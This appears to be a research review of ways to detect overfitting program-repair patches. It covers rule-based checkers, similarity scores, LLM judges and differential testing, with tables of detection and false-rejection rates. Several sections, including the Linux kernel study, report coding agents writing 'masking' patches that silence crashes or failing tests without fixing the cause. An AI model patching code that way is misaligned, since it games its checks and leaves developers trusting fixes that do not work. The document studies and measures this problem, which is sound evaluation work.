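Both studies used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Wang and colleagues' set has 248 correct patches and 654 overfitting ones. Most of the 21 tools that generated these patches stop at the first plausible patch, so the set leaves out many wrong patches that would also have passed the tests. PraPR keeps searching after the first plausible patch, and for one bug in a mathematics library it found 39 different ones, while the 21 tools together had found 7.

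Only 83 of the 1,988 PraPR patches (4.2%) are correct. Of the 1,988, 1,311 are for the 395 bugs in the older version of Defects4J, which Wang and colleagues also used. Of those 1,311 patches, 47 are correct. The other patches are for bugs from the newer version.

Each cell below gives a checker's detection rate, then the share of correct patches it rejected.

| Checker | 902 patches, 21 tools | PraPR, older bugs | PraPR, all bugs |
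|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-pattern rules | 33% / 15% | 14% / 21% | 19% / 34% |
| S3 similarity score | 79% / 54% | 97% / 89% | 96% / 95% |
| ssFix similarity score | 79% / 56% | 97% / 91% | 96% / 95% |
| CapGen similarity score | 77% / 56% | 97% / 89% | 96% / 94% |
| ODS | 95% / 27% | 82% / 70% | 81% / 74% |
| BERT embeddings | – | 78% / 36% | 73% / 41% |
| Opad with EvoSuite | 14% / 0% | 12% / 0% | 14% / 2% |
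| Opad with Randoop | 10% / 0% | 19% / 26% | 18% / 18% |
| PATCH-SIM with Randoop | 39% / 22% | 43% / 30% | – |
| PATCH-SIM with EvoSuite | 26% / 15% | – | – |

S3, ssFix and CapGen are repair tools that score how similar a patch is to the original code. Opad and PATCH-SIM run new tests generated by EvoSuite or Randoop. The ODS result on the 902 patches comes from Ye and colleagues' own evaluation. Yang and colleagues' ODS counts for all bugs seem to include the older bugs twice, so the last column subtracts one copy. Their embedding counts conflict with their percentages, and the table uses the percentages.

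A filter that rejected patches at random would, on average, reject the same share of correct and overfitting ones. On Wang and colleagues' set, every checker did better than that. On the full PraPR set, the anti-pattern rules did worse than random, because they rejected a third of the correct patches and only a fifth of the overfitting ones. Opad with Randoop did about as well as random rejection, and ODS did only slightly better. Opad with EvoSuite rarely rejected a correct patch, but it caught only one in seven overfitting patches.

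The similarity scores' 96% detection rates mean very little because nearly all the patches were rejected. Both studies accepted as many top-scoring patches as there were correct patches in the set, which for the 96% rates meant accepting 83 and rejecting the other 1,905. Choosing 83 patches at random would keep three or four correct ones on average. S3 and ssFix kept four, and CapGen kept five. On the 902 patches, random choice would keep about 68 correct ones, and the three scores kept between 108 and 113.

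The similarity scores also ranked patches worse than a random order would. For bugs with both correct and overfitting patches, PraPR produced an average of 9.6 patches per bug. In a random order, the first correct patch would come at about position 5 on average, or earlier. The similarity scores put it between positions 6 and 7. Yang and colleagues' ninth checker, which ranks patches by how predictable their code is to the language model CodeT5, put it at about position 4. They did not use this checker to reject patches.

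Wang and colleagues' other four checkers compare a patch with the reference fix, so they can be used to evaluate a repair tool but not to filter patches for a new bug. Tests that EvoSuite generated from the reference fix detected 54% of the overfitting patches and rejected 1% of the correct ones. Randoop detected 34% and rejected 2%, DiffTGen detected 31% and rejected 2%, and a comparison of likely invariants detected 74% and rejected 19%.

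Different checkers often catch different patches. In Xiong and colleagues' smaller study, PATCH-SIM missed 14 of the 27 overfitting patches that the anti-pattern rules caught. Wang and colleagues combined the rules, PATCH-SIM and a classifier trained on the similarity scores, and rejected a patch if at least two of the three did. The combination detected 52% of the overfitting patches and rejected 12% of the correct ones, both better than PATCH-SIM alone. But they trained and tested the classifier on parts of the same 902 patches, so the result doesn't show that the combination would work on PraPR's patches.

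### Why the results got worse

The similarity scores are based on the assumption that a correct patch changes little. This held on average in the 902 patches. In the PraPR set, the average ssFix and CapGen scores were slightly higher for overfitting patches than for correct ones, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The scores also depend on how a patch is written. In a charting library, PraPR replaced the condition `this.rightBlock != null` with `false`, so the block under it could never run. Deleting the block would have the same effect. On one of the ssFix measures, PraPR's version had a similarity score of 0.83 and the deletion had 0.34. A masking patch can therefore score as a small change even though it disables a large block of code. PraPR's patches for the older bugs include 54 that change a condition to `false`.

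ODS has a related weakness. Most of its 202 features ignore a swap of one variable, constant or method call for another of the same type, and PraPR typically makes such swaps. For one charting bug, PraPR produced 103 plausible patches. ODS accepted 23 of them, but only two were correct. Eleven of the 23 just replaced one method call with another.

The anti-pattern rules miss these swaps too. Another overfitting patch changed `calculateBottomInset(h)` to `h`, which matches none of the seven rules. The rules also reject some correct patches that are cruder than a developer's fix. One such patch disabled an early return by changing its condition to `false && parent.isAssign()`. Yang and colleagues' matching treats this as removing an if-statement, and rule 7 would reject it anyway because it forbids trivial conditions.

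The rules' decline may be partly due to differences in how the two studies applied them. Wang and colleagues checked each patch by hand, whereas Yang and colleagues relied on PraPR's types of edit. Even with the manual check, only five of the seven rules caught any incorrect patches, and each of those five also rejected correct ones.

The evidence against the BERT embeddings is weaker than Yang and colleagues suggest. They emphasise the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary score that was below 20% on all their PraPR sets. Random guessing would score only about 4% or 5% on these sets, because so few of the patches are correct. On the older bugs, the classifier detected 78% of the incorrect patches, the same share as in Tian and colleagues' original test, and rejected a smaller share of the correct ones (36% instead of 47%). The results on the newer bugs are more concerning, because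 detection fell to 66% and false rejections rose to 47%.

PATCH-SIM was already rejecting correct patches before anyone tested it on patches from PraPR. It kept all 29 correct patches in Xiong and colleagues' original test, but Wang and colleagues found that it rejected 51 of the 237 in theirs. Only one verdict changed among the 24 correct patches that both studies tested, so nearly all of the difference comes from the additional patches.

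Fixes written by people caused even more trouble. Yang and colleagues ran four checkers on the developers' own fixes, where every rejection is a mistake:

| Checker | Developers' fixes rejected |
|---|---|
| Opad with EvoSuite | 14% |
| Opad with Randoop | 21% |
| PATCH-SIM | 37% |
| ODS | 42% |

They attribute many of Opad's and PATCH-SIM's errors to larger changes in the program's structure, and warn that better repair tools will make more such changes. Language models can write patches like these, so low false-rejection rates on small, mechanical edits may not hold for patches written by language models.

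### How the share of correct candidates changes the result

Even if a filter's detection and false-rejection rates never changed, its results would differ greatly between sets of patches. On the PraPR set, a filter that detects 90% of overfitting patches and rejects 10% of correct ones would accept about 75 of the 83 correct patches and about 190 of the 1,905 overfitting ones. Only 28% of the accepted patches would be correct.

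In general, if *p* is the share of candidates that are correct, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, then:

```text
share of accepted patches that are correct
    = p(1 - f) / (p(1 - f) + (1 - p)(1 - d))
```

The table shows the same filter applied to three sets of patches. The middle row uses the 107 plausible patches that GPT-4o produced in Ho and colleagues' study, 39 of which were correct.

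| Candidates | Correct before filtering | Correct among accepted | Correct among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PraPR | 4% | 28% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 84% | 6% |
| A stronger generator | 60% | 93% | 14% |

A developer could trust the accepted patches much more in the last row, although the filter is no better. But one in seven of the patches it rejects there is correct, compared with one in two hundred for PraPR, so false rejections do more harm as repair tools improve.

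Accuracy does not reflect any of this, because the filter classifies 90% of the patches correctly in every row. Rejecting every patch would be 96% accurate on the PraPR set, but only 40% accurate if 60% of the candidates were correct.

Precision, the share of rejected patches that are overfitting, can be misleading in the same way. The anti-pattern rules had a precision of 93% on the PraPR set, but rejecting patches at random would give about 96%.

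These calculations also help explain a large fall in the ODS results. Of the patches ODS accepted, 84% were correct in the set of 902, but only 6% were correct among PraPR's patches for the older bugs. PraPR produces so few correct patches that this share would have dropped to about 34% even if ODS had kept its original detection and false-rejection rates. The rest of the fall occurred because ODS performed worse on the PraPR patches.

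### How reliable are the labels?

All of these rates depend on researchers knowing which patches are correct. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues tested this by asking 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight repair tools. Each patch went to five developers, who could say that it was semantically equivalent to the reference fix, that it wasn't, or that they didn't know.

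All five gave the same answer for 118 patches (62%), or 155 if we ignore the "I don't know" answers. Most of the five agreed on one answer for 187 patches, and for 89% of those, the majority's answer matched the label from the researchers who had published the patches.

The labels of correct patches were less reliable than that figure suggests. The researchers had labelled 43 of the 187 patches as correct, but most of the developers judged 10 of them to be incorrect. In the PraPR set, the anti-pattern rules rejected 28 of the 83 patches labelled correct, or 34%. If 10 of those 83 were also mislabelled and were really overfitting, the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 38%, depending on how many of the 10 the rules had rejected.

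One disputed patch concerns a stopwatch class. The developers' fix records the stopping time only if the watch is running, while Nopol's patch records it only if the stored stopping time is -1. To tell whether these conditions are equivalent, a reviewer has to work out how every other method in the class changes the stored time.

A patch can also be correct without being equivalent to the reference fix. Given the expiry time "soon", patch C crashes, and another patch might return `False`. The two aren't equivalent, but the project's developers might accept either. The raters in this study hadn't worked on the projects, as Wu and colleagues note, so they could only infer what the developers would have accepted.

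### Filters that discard correct fixes

Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, measured how filters affect the number of bugs a repair tool fixes, which is what developers who use the tool care about. They applied several filters to ranked lists of patches from ten repair tools and checked whether the patch then at the top was correct. Three existing filters (PATCH-SIM, ODS and Shibboleth, which combines test runs with features of the code) removed between 24 and 118 correct patches from the top of the lists.

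With PRISM, Song and Oh's own filter, nine more correct patches ranked first than with no filter. Wu and colleagues report totals of 176 without a filter, 127 with PATCH-SIM and 185 with PRISM.

The results for one of the ten tools, TBar, show the trade-off:

| Filter | Bugs with a correct patch first | Bugs with a correct patch anywhere | Patches to read before the first fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
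| None | 29 | 37 | 142 |
| PATCH-SIM | 22 | 28 | 84 |
| ODS | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| Shibboleth | 25 | 37 | 126 |
| PRISM | 32 | 37 | 96 |

ODS cut the number of patches to read by 80%, but it removed every correct patch for 22 of the 37 bugs. For the bugs that still had a correct patch, a developer would read about two patches per fix with ODS, compared with about four without a filter. ODS might suit a developer with little time and many bugs, but it is a poor choice if each bug matters.

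Song and Oh illustrate the problem using two patches that make the same edit, reversing a null check. In one method, the original code returned early when a dataset existed and crashed when it didn't, so reversing the check is the correct fix. In the other, the original check was sensible, and reversing it makes the method either crash or return null. ODS rejected both patches, including the correct one.

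PRISM can distinguish them because it looks at how a patch changes the program's behaviour. It analyses the code before and after the patch without running it, and records 66 features, such as whether the patch removes a null-pointer crash or makes a method always return the same value. It then learns a logical formula that describes correct patches. Training keeps a chosen share of the correct examples and, within that limit, rejects as many incorrect ones as possible.

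Some of these features should help detect masking patches. A Python version of the check for constant methods would count against D and R, which return `True` for every token they can decode, but not against E or G, which still return `False` for an expired integer token. Another feature could lead PRISM to rate masking patches as correct, because an important part of its formula treats removing a null-pointer crash as a sign of a correct patch, and masking patches often remove crashes too.

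### Patches from neural networks and language models

Wang and colleagues' set includes 73 patches from SequenceR, a neural network that generates repaired code directly. The anti-pattern rules detected only 4 of its 56 overfitting patches (7%), compared with 48% of those from the heuristic search tools, and rejected none of its 17 correct patches. Wang and colleagues explain that learned repair tools seldom make the edits that the rules describe. PATCH-SIM detected 13 of the 55 overfitting SequenceR patches it could process, but rejected 6 correct ones.

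SequenceR is much older and weaker than current language models, and 73 patches from one tool can't establish a general rate. But the result fits the editing habits that Ebrahimi and colleagues found in newer models.

In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) tested a learned patch selector on patches from language models. A selector chooses one candidate for each bug and doesn't reject the others outright, so the results don't include a detection rate. One archive holds 55,466 candidates that RepairLLaMA, a language model for program repair, generated for 488 Defects4J bugs. Many had passed the tests, but nobody had reviewed them. Researchers often count such patches as incorrect, which can change which selector appears to perform best.

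Nafis instead calculates the best and worst possible results for each selector. Suppose that selectors A and B each choose patches for three bugs:

- On bug 1, A's patch is correct and B's is wrong.
- On bug 2, A's patch is unreviewed and B's is wrong.
- On bug 3, A's patch is wrong and B's is unreviewed.

A's lead in success rate is (1 + *a* − *b*) / 3, where *a* is 1 if A's unreviewed patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the same for B's. The lead could be 0, 1/3 or 2/3, so the comparison is *open* because the selectors might be tied. If a new test shows that B's unreviewed patch is wrong, A leads by at least 1/3 and the comparison is *decided*.

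More tests can't settle every comparison. Without bug 1, A's lead would be (*a* − *b*) / 2. Tests can show that a patch is wrong but can't prove that it is correct, so the most they could establish is a tie. To establish more than that, someone would have to confirm that one of the unreviewed patches is correct. Nafis learned this when three rounds of testing, which took 34.7 hours of computing, failed to decide such a comparison.

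As with the PraPR patches, success on one set of patches did not guarantee success on another. On the RepairLLaMA patches, the existing labels were enough to decide 12 of 16 comparisons between the learned selector and simpler methods, and with more evidence the selector won all 16. But on two other benchmarks it lost to a very simple method that picks the most common patch among the candidates.

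Nafis also found errors in the archived test results. Language models sometimes reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and such a copy should pass the tests. On bugs for which both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, the archives recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. A classifier trained on these results could learn to label correct GPT-4 patches as incorrect.

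Wu and colleagues conclude that a checker tuned on small template edits needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it for coding agents' patches that span several files. The rates for older tools also don't show how well a checker detects masking patches, because neither Wang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues count those patches separately. The 54 PraPR patches that change a condition to `false` are only candidates, since disabling a condition is sometimes the right fix.

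## How well do language models judge patches?

An LLM judge is a large language model used to assess whether a patch is correct. Unlike a trained classifier, it needs no labelled patches. It can also process a bug report written in plain language, so it may infer what the developers intended. But it can misinterpret the report, or identify a defect and still accept the patch.

### What a judge receives and returns

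In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) define a judge as a model that takes something to evaluate, the criteria to apply and sometimes a reference, such as a known good solution. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions. Only five of the 42 studies they reviewed had a model judge patches.

A language model may judge patches by criteria other than correctness. The judge in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* predicts whether engineers would find a patch acceptable, so it may reject a working patch for its style or for using an old library.

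Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels from people or from stronger tests. Papers often report "recall" for valid patches, the share of valid patches that the judge accepts. A judge with high recall rejects few valid patches, but it can still accept many bad ones.

### Rubrics for sanitizer bugs

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied bugs that Google's sanitizers found. Sanitizers check a running program for errors such as reads of uninitialised memory.

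The researchers first tested how well people agree. Three of them judged 52 test-passing patches for five bugs, and each wrote their own requirements for a valid fix. Their agreement was only 0.31 on Fleiss' kappa. When two of them used the same requirements, their agreement rose to between 0.53 and 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters. They then designed a template for a *rubric*, which states the bug's root cause, lists what a valid fix must do and gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes.

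For the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each of 50 bugs from the bug description and the reference fix. One developer edited each draft and another checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts. In 31 they removed unnecessary requirements, such as keeping the change minimal, in 10 they loosened requirements that were too specific to the reference fix, and in 9 they corrected errors such as a wrong root cause.

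Gemini then judged patches from the bug description, the patch and the finished rubric. It returned its reasoning, a verdict and a short justification. Three people used the same rubrics to label 115 test-passing patches, and after discussion they counted 44 as valid and 71 as invalid. The published rates imply these counts for four versions of the judge:

| What guides the judge | Invalid patches rejected | Valid patches rejected | Cohen's kappa |
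|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric revised by people | 49 of 71 (69%) | 3 of 44 (7%) | 0.57 |
| Unrevised rubric | 52 of 71 (73%) | 15 of 44 (34%) | 0.38 |
| Unrevised rubric, no template | 36 of 71 (51%) | 8 of 44 (18%) | 0.29 |
| Reference fix alone | 42 of 71 (59%) | 7 of 44 (16%) | 0.39 |

The human revision did not help the judge catch more invalid patches. Its benefit was to cut false rejections from 15 to 3.

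The judge with revised rubrics did better on the 81 patches that all three people had labelled the same way before any discussion. It rejected 38 of 46 invalid patches (83%) and 2 of 35 valid ones, for a kappa of 0.75. These figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, because an error in a rubric could lead both the people and the judge to the same wrong label. The judge disagreed with the people on 25 of the full set of 115 patches. It missed a requirement in 10 of these cases and treated unnecessary changes differently in 9, and the rubric was unclear in the other 6.

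Shi and colleagues also ran the judge on 504 patches that passed the tests reproducing the bugs. It rejected 219 of them (43.5%):

| Reason for rejection | Share of the 219 |
|---|---|
| Breaks a specific requirement in the rubric | 60.6% |
| Does not address the root cause | 26.6% |
| Fixes only part of the problem | 7.3% |
| Introduces a new problem | 5.5% |

The second row comes closest to a count of masking patches. Its roughly 58 patches, or 12% of the 504, include some that suppressed the sanitizer's error, but also some that misidentified the problem or changed irrelevant code. Many of the 219 patches in the first row may work, because the rubrics also cover matters such as coding style and memory management.

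Some of the rejections were also mistakes. In five cases, the judge's justification mentioned compilation errors, although the patches had passed the tests. The rubric had required a header file and its dependencies, which the patches didn't need.

### Shallow fixes for kernel crashes

Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, used a language model to judge patches for Linux kernel crashes. Their benchmark, Live-kBench, keeps adding new crashes found by a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs to make software fail. The first release has 534 bugs. A patch counts as resolving a crash if the input that triggered it doesn't trigger it again in 25 runs.

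The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares each patch with the developers' fix and commit message. It gives nine verdicts on whether the patch and the fix are equivalent, and the majority decides. The standard is strict because the two must have the same structure and logic, though variable names can differ. If C were the reference fix for the login-token bug, K would fail this test, although both are correct.

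Huang and colleagues therefore treat the share of equivalent patches as a lower bound on the share of valid patches, and the share of patches that resolve the crash as an upper bound. For Claude Opus 4.5, the bounds were 20% and 74%.

The judge agreed with 71 of 79 manual comparisons (90%). It rejected 51 of the 54 patches that people had judged not equivalent, but also 5 of the 25 equivalent ones. The test measured only how well the judge recognises equivalence, so it doesn't show how the judge would treat a correct patch with a different design.

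Among the patches that resolved a crash without matching the developers' fix, Huang and colleagues describe three common kinds of shallow repair:

- An early return avoids the check that reported the crash.
- A silent error sets a variable to a valid value when the code should return an error code.
- A hotfix stops the crash but leaves other data or error handling inconsistent.

They don't report how often each occurs, but another experiment suggests that agents learn to suppress crashes when they can test for them. With a tool that reported whether the crash still happened, an agent using Gemini 3 Pro resolved 75% of crashes instead of 58%, but the share of equivalent patches rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%. Some of the additional patches could still be correct but designed differently.

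### Which question exposes E and G?

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a program reads an uninitialised variable, and the rubric requires a specific starting value that means "unset". This requirement is useful because any starting value would silence the sanitizer. A rubric that required only initialisation would accept a patch that gave the variable a misleading value.

The same is true of the login-token function. The table shows the right answers for the masking patches E and G and the correct patches C, K and H.

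| Requirement | E | G | C | K | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the `TypeError` | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Adds no exception handler or type check | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Does not accept an unreadable expiry time, such as "soon" | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns `False` for an expired string token | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |

The first requirement repeats the failing test. The second judges the form of the edit, as anti-pattern rules do, and rejects two correct patches. The third asks directly about failing open, but another masking patch could get past it:

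```python
if isinstance(claims["exp"], str):
    return claims["exp"].isdigit()
if claims["exp"] < now:
    return False
return True
```

This patch rejects "soon" but accepts any string of digits, however old the date. Only the last requirement exposes this flaw. A rubric for fail-open behaviour should therefore cover what the function returns for inputs of the kind that used to crash it and that the original check would have rejected.

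The right answers still depend on the project. If it never allows string expiry times, C is wrong too. The rubric should also state that a wrong answer is grounds for rejection, because otherwise a judge may notice the behaviour and decide it doesn't matter.

### Reviewing patches without a reference fix

That happened often in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), an experiment in which three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Each model saw the issue and the patched repository, and could write and run its own tests. It didn't see the reference fix or the stronger tests that Shen and colleagues used to label the patches.

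The stronger tests initially labelled 60 patches wrong and 30 correct. After the reviews, language-model agents and the three researchers checked every label against written rules and changed 11. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, seven of them because the failing test required a detail that the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function. Three went from correct to wrong because they mishandled an input that no test covered. That left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

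Each model reviewed each patch at three settings for effort, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 18 (33%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 29 (53%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 30 (55%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 19 (35%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
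| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 22 (40%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 12 (22%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 20 (36%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Raising a model's effort level helped more than switching to a more expensive model. At high effort, the three models caught similar numbers of wrong patches, differing by at most three, while Opus at low effort caught fewer than Haiku at medium. Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort, but the two smaller models kept improving. Haiku at high effort cost about 8% as much as Opus at medium, but the sample is too small to show that it is as good.

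None of the settings caught much more than half of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, which is about the rate for Django under the stronger tests, 83% are correct without any review. Of the patches that Opus accepts at medium effort, 91% would be correct.

Of the 290 model reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the behaviour that made it wrong. The models may have accepted these patches because the issue didn't seem to require anything better, and in some cases they may have been right. Shen and colleagues later had Opus, one of the three reviewing models, judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked. It answered yes for 6 of the 55 wrong patches and no for 32. When reviewing at medium effort, Opus accepted 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32. No person checked Opus's answers about the requirements, but they suggest that disagreement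 about what the issues required explains part of the low detection rate.

### Rejecting correct code

Shen and colleagues' reviewers rejected few correct patches, but Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that five older models rejected many correct functions. They gave the models short Python functions and asked whether each met its written requirement. The models had no reference solution and couldn't run the code.

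Asking models for more detail often made them reject more correct code. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct functions when asked only for a yes or no, 58.5% when also asked to explain its answer, and 73.2% when asked for a fix as well. With the yes-or-no prompt, it accepted only 2.4% of the buggy functions, so stricter judgments could catch few additional bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small, false rejections on these tasks fell slightly when the prompt asked for an explanation and rose only when it also asked for a fix.

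Nearly half of the explanations for false rejections were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had invented.

Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running the model's proposed fixes. If the original function and the fix both pass the tests and give the same outputs on newly generated ones, their filter overturns the rejection. This cut the average rate of false rejections on the same tasks from 54.8% to 16.3%. The filter would be risky for masking patches, however. If a judge rejected E and proposed C, the filter would overturn that correct rejection unless the new tests included an input on which E and C give different outputs, such as an expired string token.

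Differences between the two studies could explain their results. Shen and colleagues used newer models, let them run code and told them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect. Most rejections included a concrete reproduction of the problem. But newer models can still reject a lot of correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules written in Verilog, a hardware design language.

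### Errors that change with the agent

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows why a team can't always rely on a judge's error rates after measuring them once. Three judges assessed patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from 35 versions of one coding agent, most of which used different underlying models. The judges saw only the repository's name, the issue and the patch.

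| Judge | Failing patches accepted (median agent) | Passing patches rejected (median agent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

The failing patches had failed the benchmark's own tests, so they were not plausible. The rates therefore don't show how often these judges would accept a masking patch, which passes those tests.

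On the same issues, the judges accepted failing patches from the stronger half of the agents more often than from the weaker half, by 21 to 26 percentage points. Li found the same pattern with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands. Stronger agents may write more convincing mistakes, though the study shows only an association.

This can make a new agent look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new agent each fix half of their bugs, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct patches from both. It accepts 60% of the old agent's wrong patches but 70% of the new agent's. Overall, it accepts 75% of the old agent's patches and 80% of the new agent's, so the new agent looks 5 percentage points better.

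The usual correction for a judge's errors makes this worse if the team uses the old agent's error rates:

```text
estimated success = (share accepted - false acceptance) / (true acceptance - false acceptance)
                  = (0.80 - 0.60) / (0.90 - 0.60)
                  = 0.67
```

The true figure is 0.50, so the correction increases the error from 5 points to 17. Across Li's comparisons of successive versions, it raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of the current agents' patches instead.

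### What a reference fix adds

None of these studies gave the same judge the same patches both with and without the reference fix. The closest comparison is Li's check of the labels. GPT-5.5 was given the reference fix and the developers' test changes, and reviewed 175 failing patches that at least two of the three patch-only judges had accepted. It judged 134 (77%) to be wrong. The extra information probably helped, but GPT-5.5 is also a different model from the patch-only judges.

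GPT-5.5 also reviewed 175 patches that passed the tests but were rejected by most of the judges. It agreed with the rejection for 86 of them (49%). The judges may therefore have been right to reject some of these patches because of faults that the tests missed.

Language models can misjudge patches even with a reference fix. In Shi and colleagues' study, the judge given only the reference fix accepted 29 of the 71 invalid patches. The study's rubrics also started from a reference fix, so neither that judge nor the one using rubrics could filter patches for a new bug, which has no reference fix yet.

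### Do judges share the author's mistakes?

A model that judges its own patch might misread the issue the same way both times. Several findings suggest that models miss some of the same errors, but none measures this for masking patches.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that judges tended to overrate code written by language models and underrate code written by people. In 37% of the cases where a judge accepted incorrect code, it had overlooked wrong behaviour, such as the lack of a null check that the description explicitly required. The judges assessed separate functions, not patches.

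Evidence that a judge favours its own model family is weaker. In Li's analysis of agents that use websites, one Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 percentage points less often.

Different models can also make the same mistake. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

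In Shen and colleagues' results, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors were independent, we would expect both models to accept about 13 of the wrong patches, but both accepted 21. Some of those 21 may be harder to judge or have disputed labels. Adding Haiku as a second reviewer still helped, because at least one of the two models rejected 34 wrong patches, while Opus alone rejected 29.

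Knowing the developers' fix from training didn't seem to help either. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official fixes from the issue text alone, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced every changed line that the issue didn't contain. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully recalled, compared with 27% for issues whose fix it recalled only in part. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may accept a patch because it resembles the fix it remembers, without checking the details, although the issues it remembers may also be harder to review.

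## What does comparison with a trusted fix reveal?

Differential testing runs the code, whereas an LLM judge that can see the reference fix still has to predict how a patch will behave by reading it. A tool gives the same inputs to the program with the patch and the program with the reference fix, and reports any input on which they behave differently. The reference fix serves as the oracle, so nobody has to specify the correct output for each input.

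### Patch E against patch C

The tool generates inputs that reach the code the patch changed. It then runs both versions on each input and compares their return values and exceptions. Someone has to decide what each difference means.

Suppose that patch C is the reference fix for the login-token bug, and that `now` is 1000.

| Value of "exp" | Patch E | Patch C | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | True | True | no |
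| 500 | False | False | no |
| "2000" | True | True | no |
| "500" | True | False | yes |
| "soon" | True | ValueError | yes |

The first three inputs, which resemble those in the old tests and the bug report, reveal nothing. The string "500" exposes E, which accepts a token that expired 500 seconds ago. The string "soon" also exposes E, but only if the tool compares exceptions, because C returns no value for this input. Comparing exceptions matters because a generator that tries random strings will produce many like "soon" before it produces a string of digits.

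A difference can also be harmless. Patch K is correct, but if `exp` is 1000.5 and `now` is 1000.2, K returns `True` and C returns `False`, because C drops the fraction when it converts the expiry time. If `now` is always a whole number of seconds, this input cannot occur, and the two patches agree on every ordinary token. A tool that treated every difference as an error would still reject K.

### Generated tests for Java patches

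*Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) presents DiffTGen, an early tool of this kind for Java. DiffTGen first compares the patched program with the buggy one, and uses the reference fix only to judge the differences it finds. At each change, it inserts a statement that has no effect and runs only if the buggy and patched programs would take different paths. The test generator EvoSuite then searches for inputs that reach one of these statements. If the two programs give different outputs, DiffTGen uses the fixed program to determine which output is right.

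One of the bugs was in a method that converts text such as "yes" or "true" into a boolean. It crashed on the string "tru". Nopol stopped the crash by replacing a check for a capital Y with a condition that is always true at that point. The method then treated other three-letter strings as if they began with Y, so it read "@es" as "yes". DiffTGen found this input in about 3.8 minutes. The buggy and fixed programs both return `false` for it, but the program with Nopol's patch returns `true`.

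Xin and Reiss tested DiffTGen on 89 patches from four repair tools. They considered 79 of these likely to be overfitting, and DiffTGen generated a test that exposed the overfitting for 39 of the 79 (49%).

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) studies a simpler method, random testing with ground truth. The test generators EvoSuite and Randoop write tests for the program with the reference fix and record the fixed program's behaviour as the expected result. Any patch that fails one of these tests counts as overfitting.

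Researchers applied test generation to 638 patches from 14 tools. Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of these patches as overfitting, and the generated tests caught 274 of them (72%). DiffTGen caught 143 of the same 381 (38%). On a different set of 902 patches in *Automated Patch Correctness Assessment*, EvoSuite's tests had caught 54% of the overfitting patches.

EvoSuite's advantage over DiffTGen came partly from comparing exceptions, since DiffTGen detected only differences in output values in this trial. In 32% of EvoSuite's failing tests, the reference fix threw an exception and the patch didn't. Patch E does the same on "soon", and we would expect many patches that suppress errors to do this. But the 32% is a share of tests, and one patch can fail hundreds of them, so we can't infer from it how many patches were masking.

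The method depends on the generated tests reaching the relevant code. Test suites that exposed a bad patch covered an average of 84% of the branches in the buggy class, while those that exposed none covered 51%. In the Closure compiler, where both generators achieved low coverage, the tests caught only 9 of 37 overfitting patches.

### Sixteen alarms on correct patches

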